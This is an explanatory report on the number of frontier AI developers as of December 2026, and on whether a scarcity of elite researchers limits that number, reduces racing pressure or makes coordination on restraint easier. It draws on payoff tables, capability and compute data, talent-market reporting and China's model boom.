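# Number of frontier AI contenders, racing pressure and the feasibility of coordination

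## What is the argument that few AI contenders make for safer AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Training one takes specialist researchers, huge numbers of computer chips and billions of dollars, so few organisations attempt it. A contender is an organisation that can train a model at the frontier or within a few months of it. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

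Contenders respond to one another quickly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind took first place from OpenAI on a public leaderboard in the summer of 2024, and how OpenAI released an updated model within a week and soon regained the lead. A quick release is harmless in itself, but the worry is racing pressure, the incentive to go faster or spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead. This can lead to corner-cutting, which means doing less safety work than a developer would choose to do without rivals. The usual proposed remedy is coordination, which is any formal or informal arrangement by which rivals restrain themselves together.

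One hopeful line of thought holds that the field is small enough for both problems to be manageable. It consists of four claims:

1. Elite AI researchers, the people able to push the frontier forward, are scarce.
2. Their scarcity caps the number of contenders.
3. Fewer contenders race less hard.
4. Fewer contenders agree more easily on restraint.

The parts of this argument come from separate literatures, and people who assert one part often ignore or reject the others. In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay, a venture capitalist repeats an unnamed technologist's remark that maybe 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. The remark amounts to claim 1, but it is thin evidence, and the investor adds that the number has since grown. The essay is about the leverage these researchers have over their employers. It describes the companies as racing for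 survival and never suggests that the scarcity of researchers reduces the pressure to race.

Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, also sees many of the most talented researchers gathering in a few closed labs, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks safety comes from error correction, which needs many people outside those labs who can challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Claim 3 comes mainly from mathematical models of technology races, and claim 4 from the economics of cartels and collective action.

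Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. If chips or money keep the field small, claims 1 and 2 are wrong about the cause, but claims 3 and 4 could still hold because they assume a small field, whatever the reason for it. One of claims 3 and 4 could also hold without the other. Two evenly matched labs might race hard and still reach an agreement easily, since each has only one other party to negotiate with.

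### A race between two labs, in numbers

An invented example shows why labs might race even when all of them would prefer not to. Lab A and Lab B each choose whether to race or to pace (deliberately limit the speed of capability development). If both pace, each gets 3 points. A lab that races gains 3 extra points from customers and prestige, but it also raises the risk of an accident, which takes 2 points from each lab.

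| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab A expects B to pace, racing gives A 4 points and pacing gives 3. If A expects B to race, racing gives A 2 points and pacing gives 1. A therefore races in either case. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so both labs race and end up in the bottom right corner with 2 points each. That corner is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both labs would be better off pacing, which would give them 3 points each in the top left corner, but neither can get there alone.

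This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It arises here because part of the shared risk from a developer's speed falls on others, which is called a hazard externality. A lab that races causes 4 points of damage but bears only 2 of them.

The same arithmetic gives the simplest case for claim 3. Suppose the labs split the 4 points of damage equally, however many labs there are. A single lab would bear all 4 to gain 3, so it would hold back. With two labs, racing gives each a net gain of 1 point; with four labs the net gain is 2, and with ten it is 2.6. The incentive to race grows with the number of labs, but it already exists with two, so cutting the field from ten labs to three would weaken it without changing what any lab does. A smaller prize raises the number of labs needed for racing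 to start. If racing earned a lab only 1.5 extra points, two labs would both hold back, while three would race.

This argument assumes that the labs split a fixed amount of damage, but a catastrophe might work differently. If an accident took 2 points from each lab regardless of how many labs there were, the temptation to race would stay at 1 point as the number of labs grew, and the argument would not support claim 3. Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the labs, and even a lone developer could neglect that harm.

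Claim 4 is about changing the payoffs in the table. Suppose the labs sign an agreement that takes 2 points from any lab that races. Racing against a pacing rival now yields 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from pacing. Racing against a racing rival yields 0, which is less than the 1 from pacing. Pacing is now the better choice whatever the other lab does. A promise without a penalty doesn't change the payoffs, so the agreement works only if somebody can detect racing and penalize it. This may be easier with fewer labs, since three labs form only three pairs that have to trust or watch each other, while ten form 45.

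### Three ways to count contenders

Whether there are few frontier AI contenders depends on how one counts them. The most direct method is to measure capability lag, which is how far a developer's best model trails the best model anywhere. A common measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 tests into one scale. A model scores higher if it does better on harder tests.

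How many months a gap on that scale represents depends on how fast the top scores are rising. According to Epoch AI, the top of the index rose by 14 points a year after the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. Progress in 2026 looks faster. Epoch AI's figures show that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, which implies a rate of roughly 24 points a year. The best scores fit that rate, rising from about 152 in December 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, to about 174 in November 2026. A gap of 3 points therefore means about two and a half months at the older pace and one and a half at the newer one.

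The bar for counting as a contender also has to rise as the frontier advances. Korinek and Vipra found that by September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals a year earlier. Not all 14 were contenders by then. The number of developers past a fixed level can only grow, even if the number near the frontier stays small for years.

A second method counts developers by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Training compute is hard to fake, but companies mostly don't publish it, so analysts use a cruder measure, the total computing capacity a developer uses for research, training and serving customers. Hannah Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urges companies to publish the training compute for each of their models.

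Economists have a third method for industries whose members differ a lot in size. They square each firm's market share, add up the squares and divide one by the total to get the effective number of firms. If five developers have shares of 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent, the squares are 0.1225, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.265. The effective number is about 3.8, meaning the industry is about as concentrated as one with 3.8 equal firms. Five equal firms would give exactly five. If one firm had 80 percent and four others had 5 percent each, the figure would be about 1.5.

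The effective number indicates how concentrated resources are, but it can understate how much small developers matter for AI safety. Removing the 5 percent firm in the example lowers the figure only from 3.8 to 3.4, yet a developer with a small share and a nearly frontier model can break an agreement as thoroughly as a giant can. A plain list of capable developers is better for identifying who would have to sign.

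### The field in December 2026

Two developers share first place on capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in late October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Anthropic and OpenAI then released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts at the top of the index. By 26 November, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) put both companies at about 174 in *AI* and called the frontier a two-horse race.

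Google's position shows how quickly such a verdict can become outdated. On 27 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Gemini 4 Argon at 50. One day later, Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, took the lead with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). So describing this as a race between two developers seems too narrow, and three is the safer count. Results on a separate set of 206 professional tasks also support this count. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and judged Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon much improved, though overrated.

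Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer (formerly xAI), rank behind these three. Both beat the leaders on some tests and trail them on others. Meta's Muse Wonder, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, all outscored Gemini 4 Carbon in the Artificial Analysis test of long office-style assignments. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the overall index when the leader had 58, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had 32. Amazon and the French company Mistral also train large models. Neither had the top score on any of the new index's nine tests when it launched, but that is weak evidence of how far behind they are.

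The measured gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model depends heavily on the tests. The gap was 3 points on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index. It was 12 points on the new version, which relies more on questions that developers can't see in advance, even though the models had not become worse.

User votes show almost no difference between the leading companies' models. Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In its mid-November ranking, reported by IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the first two places, Meta was third and Anthropic fourth. The best Chinese models were about 40 points behind. By the scoring formula that Korinek and Vipra give, a 40-point lead means winning about 56 percent of votes. OpenAI had no model in the top eight even though it ties for the lead on Epoch's index, probably because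 Arena measures what users like, as IT之家 warns. In March 2026, Arena had xAI in second place and four companies within 25 points of one another, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The table gives a rough count of contenders in early December 2026, depending on how large a lag is allowed. The top three are based on index scores. For Chinese developers as a group, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Meta's and SpaceXAI's places are estimates from single tests and user votes, and the last row is even rougher.

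| Lag allowed | Developers inside it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| About three months | also Google | 3 |
| About six months | also, probably, Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot | 6 |
| About a year | also, probably, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba; possibly Amazon and Mistral | 9 to 11 |

The field has two members or about ten, depending on how contenders are counted, which people who talk about "a few labs" rarely specify. These figures also compare only models that outsiders can test, while the frontier includes models that nobody outside a company has used, including one at OpenAI. Parekh reproduces OpenAI's chart of how well each of its models predicts text, where lower scores are better. GPT-6 Astra scores about 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.76 and an unreleased internal model 0.73. If the step from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model matters as much as the previous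 step did, some followers are further behind the true frontier than public scores suggest.

Compute appears to be more evenly distributed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five American developers at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
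| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

These shares give an effective number of about 4.5. If Google's true figure is at the top of Epoch's wide range, around 2.5 million, the effective number falls to about 4.1. Contenders can also be counted here with a threshold. Including OpenAI itself, three developers had at least two thirds of OpenAI's compute, four had at least half, and all five had at least a third.

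The data cover only five firms, so none of this can show more than five. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive despite having fewer resources, and they would belong on a fuller list. The shares are also a year old. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

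The companies on the list are also not fully independent of each other. SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and in 2024 Korinek and Vipra listed Google's parent company and Amazon among Anthropic's investors. It isn't obvious from the number of contenders whether such ties reduce rivalry or just fund it.

### What each claim needs

The argument holds only if elite researchers, who may well be scarce today, stay scarce. The supply of people able to extend the frontier would have to grow more slowly than the labs' demand for them, even though the Brookings essay puts pay for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more, which ought to attract others to the field. AI systems would also have to remain poor substitutes for these researchers.

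The scarcity of researchers limits the number of contenders only if researchers run out before money and chips do. xAI is evidence against this. Korinek and Vipra report that it had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, and they conclude that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Researchers would also have to stay at their current companies. Anthropic was founded by a group who left OpenAI, which created another contender without adding to the world's supply of researchers.

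Fewer contenders will race less hard if racing pressure depends on how many rivals a developer has. But it may depend more on how close the nearest rival is. If closeness drives the pressure, three contenders can race as hard as ten. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

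For a small number of contenders to make agreement easier, the parties must be able to check on each other, and each must expect to lose more than it gains by breaking the deal. The deal must also include every developer that could overtake its members while it lasts, so the lag used in the count above should match the length of the deal. If followers keep moving at the frontier's pace, a three-month halt needs the three leaders, a six-month halt needs about six developers, at least one of them Chinese, and a year-long halt needs nine or more. If followers learn mainly by copying the leaders, they would slow down once the leaders stopped, and a smaller group might be enough.

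## Does a shortage of elite researchers limit who can reach the frontier?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who can lead the building of a frontier model. The Brookings figure of 100 people is a guess, and Reuters' *AI Giants Throw Millions at Rare 10,000x AI Talent* (2025) gives estimates from a dozen to a thousand. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* cites a recruiter's estimate that 200 people in China alone can lead large-scale pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. These estimates probably count different skills, since few people have run a known method on thousands of chips and even fewer can find a better method. All of them are far smaller than the thousands or tens of thousands of people who, by Brookings' account, could do most jobs at an ordinary technology company.

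Labs hire as if elite researchers were scarce. Meta led the 2025 hiring contest. It paid about $14.3 billion for roughly 49 percent of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to Neuron Makers' *The Talent War*. Wang's new laboratory hired eight researchers from OpenAI in two weeks, and OpenAI's research chief compared the losses to a home robbery, according to IT168's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界* (2026). The same article puts the largest pay packages at $300 million over four years, but says some of the figures are inflated, since Meta's technology chief and the recruits denied reports of $100 million signing bonuses.

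### High pay and blocked entry

High pay shows that one more researcher is very valuable to a company that already has chips. Korinek and Vipra point out that good engineers reduce the amount of compute a model needs. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and a new recruit finds a way to get the same results with 1 percent less. The lab saves $100 million, more than enough to cover a pay package of $75 million a year. It would pay that much even if dozens of rivals already had complete teams.

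Evidence that a shortage of elite researchers blocks entry would be a company that had enough money and chips but failed to build a frontier model because it couldn't find enough of them.

Pay makes entry more expensive. Korinek and Vipra note that newcomers often have to hire from the market leaders at a premium, and that higher salaries bring in few extra experts in the short run because the expertise takes years to acquire. At the $5 million a year that Brookings gives for standout researchers, a team of 100 would cost $500 million a year and a team of 300 would cost $1.5 billion. That would rule out most start-ups, but it is a small part of a leading lab's bill. Anthropic, for example, has raised $141 billion and made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to the stock market filing discussed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

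### How many teams a pool of researchers allows

If every team needs some minimum number of elite researchers, the largest possible number of teams is the total number of elite researchers divided by that minimum.

| Elite researchers in the world | Minimum of 30 per team | Minimum of 100 | Minimum of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 teams | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 10 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 30 | 10 |

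People who cite the size of the pool seldom give a minimum team size, yet a pool of 1,000 could staff three teams or 33, depending on that minimum. The best evidence comes from small teams that reached the frontier, because the minimum can be no larger than a team that succeeded. According to 财经故事荟 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿*, the technical report for DeepSeek's V4 model has nearly 300 authors, which gives a rough upper bound. DeepSeek is probably within about a year of the frontier, so this bounds the team size that a follower needs. The bound is loose because such a long author list will include many people who are not elite researchers.

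The number of developers already in the field provides a second check. At least nine are probably within a year of the frontier. If each needed 300 elite researchers, together they would employ 2,700, nearly three times the highest estimate Reuters gives, which is 1,000. So either the pool is larger than insiders think or a team needs far fewer elite researchers. With a pool of 1,000, nine teams could average at most 111 each. With a pool of only 100, they could average at most 11, and a very small core must be enough to stay within a year of the leaders. Either way, scarcity hasn't stopped these nine developers from getting that close. It could still limit the number of teams at the very front, where each may need more elite researchers.

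Dividing the pool of researchers by the minimum team size gives the maximum number of teams only if no lab employs more people than it needs, which is unrealistic. Suppose the pool is 1,000 and the minimum is 100, but three leaders employ 250 each. The remaining 250 are enough for two more teams, so the maximum falls from ten teams to five. A leader might therefore keep rivals out by overhiring, even if the world has enough researchers for more teams.

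Recent moves between labs point towards that kind of concentration. IT168 reports that about 50 researchers and engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic and Meta in a year. It also cites the data firm SignalFire, which found in February 2026 that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to join OpenAI. Within three days in June, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind today's language models, left it for OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) likens the leading labs to one tightly connected ecosystem. Such moves change which lab is strongest but don't add a contender.

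Other departures do create new companies. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three senior researchers to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate science and engineering. The founders still needed computing power from another company. 财经故事荟 reports that Google tried to keep them, then planned to invest in Discovery Loop and supply it with cloud computing.

### What happened to the entrants

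Some entrants began with money and computing power and then hired researchers, while others began with famous researchers and used their reputations to raise money. The investment firm Sequoia Capital described a shift from the first kind to the second. By its account, high costs had first reduced the field to five "finalists": Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek then entered, presenting talent as their main advantage.

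xAI belongs to the group that led with money. Elon Musk started it in March 2023 with 11 co-founders. It recruited from the same pool as everybody else during its 17-month climb into the top three, so the pool had room for at least one more team in 2023 and 2024. A dozen founders is only a lower limit on the staff it took, since the company kept hiring, and its full research headcount in August 2024 would be a much better guide to the minimum than anything known about DeepSeek.

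Meta was rebuilding more than entering the field, since it had the fifth-ranked model in Korinek and Vipra's 2024 table and later slipped. *Neuron Makers* reports that Meta's new laboratory absorbed its older research groups, including the one Yann LeCun had founded a decade before. Like xAI, now SpaceXAI, Meta is probably within six months of the frontier. The hiring campaign didn't put it in first place, but it shows that a company with money and chips can still assemble a competitive team.

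Talent-first companies have a weaker record so far. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which investors valued at $12 billion in July 2025. A year later it released its first model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them at a time (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). The company called it "not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (quoted in Constantin, *Thinking Machines Inkling*, 2026).

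Pretraining Inkling took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly half the usual estimate for the original GPT-4, which came out three years earlier. This figure is based on Inkling's 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words, or the equivalent for images and sound), since training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Methods have improved since GPT-4, so Inkling can be much better on less compute, but its makers were not working at the scale of the leaders.

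Thinking Machines has also struggled to keep its people. It lost four co-founders in a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Within days of leaving, one of them, Lilian Weng, rejoined OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI (Constantin, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, 2026). Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* reports that a third of the team has left, some for Meta. Investors don't seem put off. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports that the company is seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more. Of these cases, this one comes closest to blocked entry, but the company was short of both people and compute, so the case doesn't show which shortage mattered more.

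Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no product when its valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to $32 billion in April 2025, according to Neuron Makers. It can't be counted as a contender or a failure because it hasn't released a model to measure. Mistral, which three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta started in Paris in 2023, has released models and is possibly within a year of the frontier. Microsoft is one of its investors.

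The two companies that led with money are closer to the frontier than the three Western companies that led with talent. This is consistent with compute and capital being scarcer than researchers, but five cases are too few to prove it. Musk's co-founders were also unusually strong hires, and Safe Superintelligence may not be trying to release anything soon. DeepSeek fits this explanation less well because it came close to the frontier with fewer resources.

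Larger companies absorbed three earlier start-ups. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Korinek and Vipra describe similar deals between Amazon and Adept and between Google DeepMind and Character.ai. The start-ups already had research teams, so a lack of researchers doesn't explain why they stopped competing. But the larger companies paid to get those researchers, which is what one would expect if talent was also scarce.

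### Compute, capital and a contest with one survivor

The cost of training alone could keep the field small. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that developers' spending on compute for frontier models grows about 3.1-fold a year. If that rate held, the compute to train a frontier model in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion. Such estimates normally cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it, so the real cost of entry is higher.

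Rising costs reduce the number of developers that a market can support unless revenue grows as fast. Suppose developers together have $20 billion a year left after running costs, and each must spend $4 billion to stay at the frontier. The market can support five. If the cost triples to $12 billion while the money available doubles to $40 billion, the market can support only three. Investors can keep more companies going for a while by covering losses, so the number of developers also depends on access to capital.

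Naudé and Dimitri's all-pay contest, a mathematical model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, reaches a small field without any limit on researchers. In an all-pay contest every competitor pays for its effort, but only the winner gets the prize. A team's chance of winning in this model is

a × x / (b + X)

where x is the team's own effort, X is the total effort of all teams, a is the highest chance of success that its technology allows, and b is the difficulty of the research. Each team tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible without expecting a loss.

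Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, and a is 0.8 and b is 2 for both teams. A unit of effort costs the strong team $10 billion and the weak team $12.5 billion. The strong team can afford 6 units, which give it a 0.8 × 6 / 8, or 60 percent, chance of winning. It therefore expects $60 billion in winnings, exactly what it has spent. The weak team could expect at most $10 billion for each unit it added, less than the $12.5 billion cost, so it stays out. Several teams take part only if they are exactly equally competitive. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of teams is unlikely ever to be very large.

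The result depends on the strong team spending everything it can afford. If it maximised profit instead, it would invest only 2 units when alone, leaving room for the weak team to enter. In the resulting Nash equilibrium, the strong team invests about 1.3 units and the weak team about 3.1. Real developers fall somewhere between these two strategies, and they also earn revenue from models that come second or third. That probably explains why there are several real contenders but only one team in the basic model.

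This contest model would represent a shortage of researchers as a higher cost per unit of effort, just as it would expensive chips, so it can't show which input keeps teams out. In the model, small cost differences can drive out most teams even when all of them could hire enough researchers, so a small number of contenders is not in itself evidence of a shortage.

### New researchers and the spread of methods

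The supply of researchers grows slowly. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025) notes that an AI doctorate takes years to earn, but recalls similar rushes to hire internet networking specialists in the 1990s and wireless experts in the 2000s. Hiring by the labs may slow the growth in supply further. The share of new AI PhD graduates going into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022, according to Korinek and Vipra. *The Atlantic*, cited by IT168, counted more than 80 professors who left American universities for four leading labs. Those professors can no longer teach large classes, though they may train younger colleagues on the job.

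A bigger pool of elite researchers doesn't guarantee more contenders. If the pool doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 while the minimum team grew from 100 to 300, the maximum number of teams would fall from ten to six.

Know-how can spread faster than universities produce researchers. Researchers call a model's size, data mix, order of training and many small tricks its "recipe". 智能涌现 describes how people carry recipes from one company to another, sometimes sharing them as early as the job interview. Published papers and open-weight models such as Inkling spread some of the same knowledge for free. A recipe saves a newcomer from expensive failed experiments and lets less experienced staff repeat work that once needed an expert. It is less useful for getting ahead of the company that wrote it.

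### AI as a substitute for researchers

AI could loosen the limit more quickly than any of this. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In November 2026 they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

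Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers would give Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas, and that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. In his formula, progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46 percent, while doubling both doubles it.

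With AI help, a team should need fewer people for the same work. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that individual Anthropic researchers were getting more than twice as much done because of coding agents, though some of his colleagues disagree. If he is right, a team of 300 could do its old work with 150 people, and a pool of 1,000 would allow six teams instead of three. But leaders that have the same tools and keep all 300 people will advance the frontier faster, so 150 people may no longer be enough for a follower to keep up.

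The formula Tadepalli uses also shows how hard it is to make up for a shortage of chips with labour. A lab with a tenth of the leader's research compute would need about 6.6 times as much research labour to match the leader's pace. Estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI's compute at about 2.8 times SpaceXAI's. If both devoted the same share to research, SpaceXAI would have needed about 2.3 times OpenAI's research labour to keep pace. AI systems could supply some of that labour, but those systems also need chips.

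Leading labs may also use better AI internally than they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that companies have stronger unreleased models and use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their AIs as outsiders do. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described how a lab with better internal models could build the next version faster and pull further ahead. Labs also keep some of their know-how private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

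On balance, AI help with research seems likely to make researchers less of a limit and compute more of one. A newcomer will need fewer experts to build a good model, but more chips to stay within a few months of the best. Public scores don't yet show the leaders widening their lead, but those scores leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

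## What does China's "battle of a hundred models" show about scarcity?

China is a useful test of the claim that scarce researchers limit the number of contenders, because its developers began with little experience of building frontier models. American export rules also restrict the chips they can buy. Even so, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies, universities and institutes announced so many models that state media adopted the phrase "battle of a hundred models".

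### The boom and the shakeout

China soon had more than a hundred models. Caixin Global's *Year in Review* (2023) cites CCID Consulting's count of about 130 Chinese language models launched between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them in the last seven months of that period. By July 2025 the official figure was 1,509 large models out of 3,755 worldwide, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). Regulators approved fewer models for public release. They cleared the first eight in August 2023 and later raised the total to 117, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*.

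Investors expected a shakeout almost from the start, and The Japan Times (2023) reported their warnings about costs and profits that September. The pressure grew in May 2024, when DeepSeek launched its V2 model at a fraction of its rivals' prices. Within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices, in some cases by more than 90 percent or to zero. Companies with other businesses could absorb the losses more easily than start-ups. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training the largest models in early 2025 because of the cost, and another start-up, Baichuan, turned to medicine. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said the contest had "caused a huge waste of resources, especially computing power", according to the China Media Project.

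The main developers still training large models in late 2026 include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which have other large businesses, and the younger companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. They are not all independent of one another, since MERICS found that Alibaba had invested in at least five of the leading start-ups.

### How many came close to the frontier

The scarcity argument predicts that few developers will come within months of the frontier. It doesn't predict how many will release a model, since a small team can train a modest model or adapt somebody else's. The totals above also count models, not developers, and one company may release dozens.

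That distance is hard to measure because the result depends on the method. Suppose the best American model scored 50 in January and 60 in May, and a Chinese model scores 55 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if matched to the January model, four if matched to the May model, and six if matched to a straight line between them. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitting a line because models come out at irregular intervals.

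Government testers have made several such estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in CAISI (2026) and then Z.ai's June 2026 model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared both models' hacking skills with those of closed models. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry made the same comparison for Z.ai's next model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

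| Chinese model | Skill | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

These lags are consistent with Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023. They look more trustworthy than the 2.7 percent difference between the best American and Chinese models that Stanford's AI Index gave in April, reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability, particularly on tests that developers have seen. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On a programming test that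 CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

Individual skills also vary a lot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's July model well behind the newest American ones. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models scored 76 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

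As the count for December 2026 showed, at least four Chinese developers (Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) are probably within a year of the frontier, with Moonshot the closest. CAISI's estimate would have put Z.ai about six months behind in June, though later test scores place it further back. None of the four has ever led, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 was American. China therefore has over a hundred developers that have released a model, about four that have come close to the frontier and none that have led.

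### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

The best evidence on where such teams find their people comes from a study of DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to look up the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers, and could trace the affiliations of 201. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24 percent) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. For 31 of those 49, the American stay lasted one year.

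Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had purely Chinese careers. Experience abroad was more common in the company's core group. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers.

The data have some errors. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* warns that one researcher's profile can include another's publications. The American affiliations in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Pfizer, so the catalogue may have confused some DeepSeek staff with people of the same name, which would exaggerate their foreign experience. But a catalogue built from publications will also miss foreign degrees that led to no publications.

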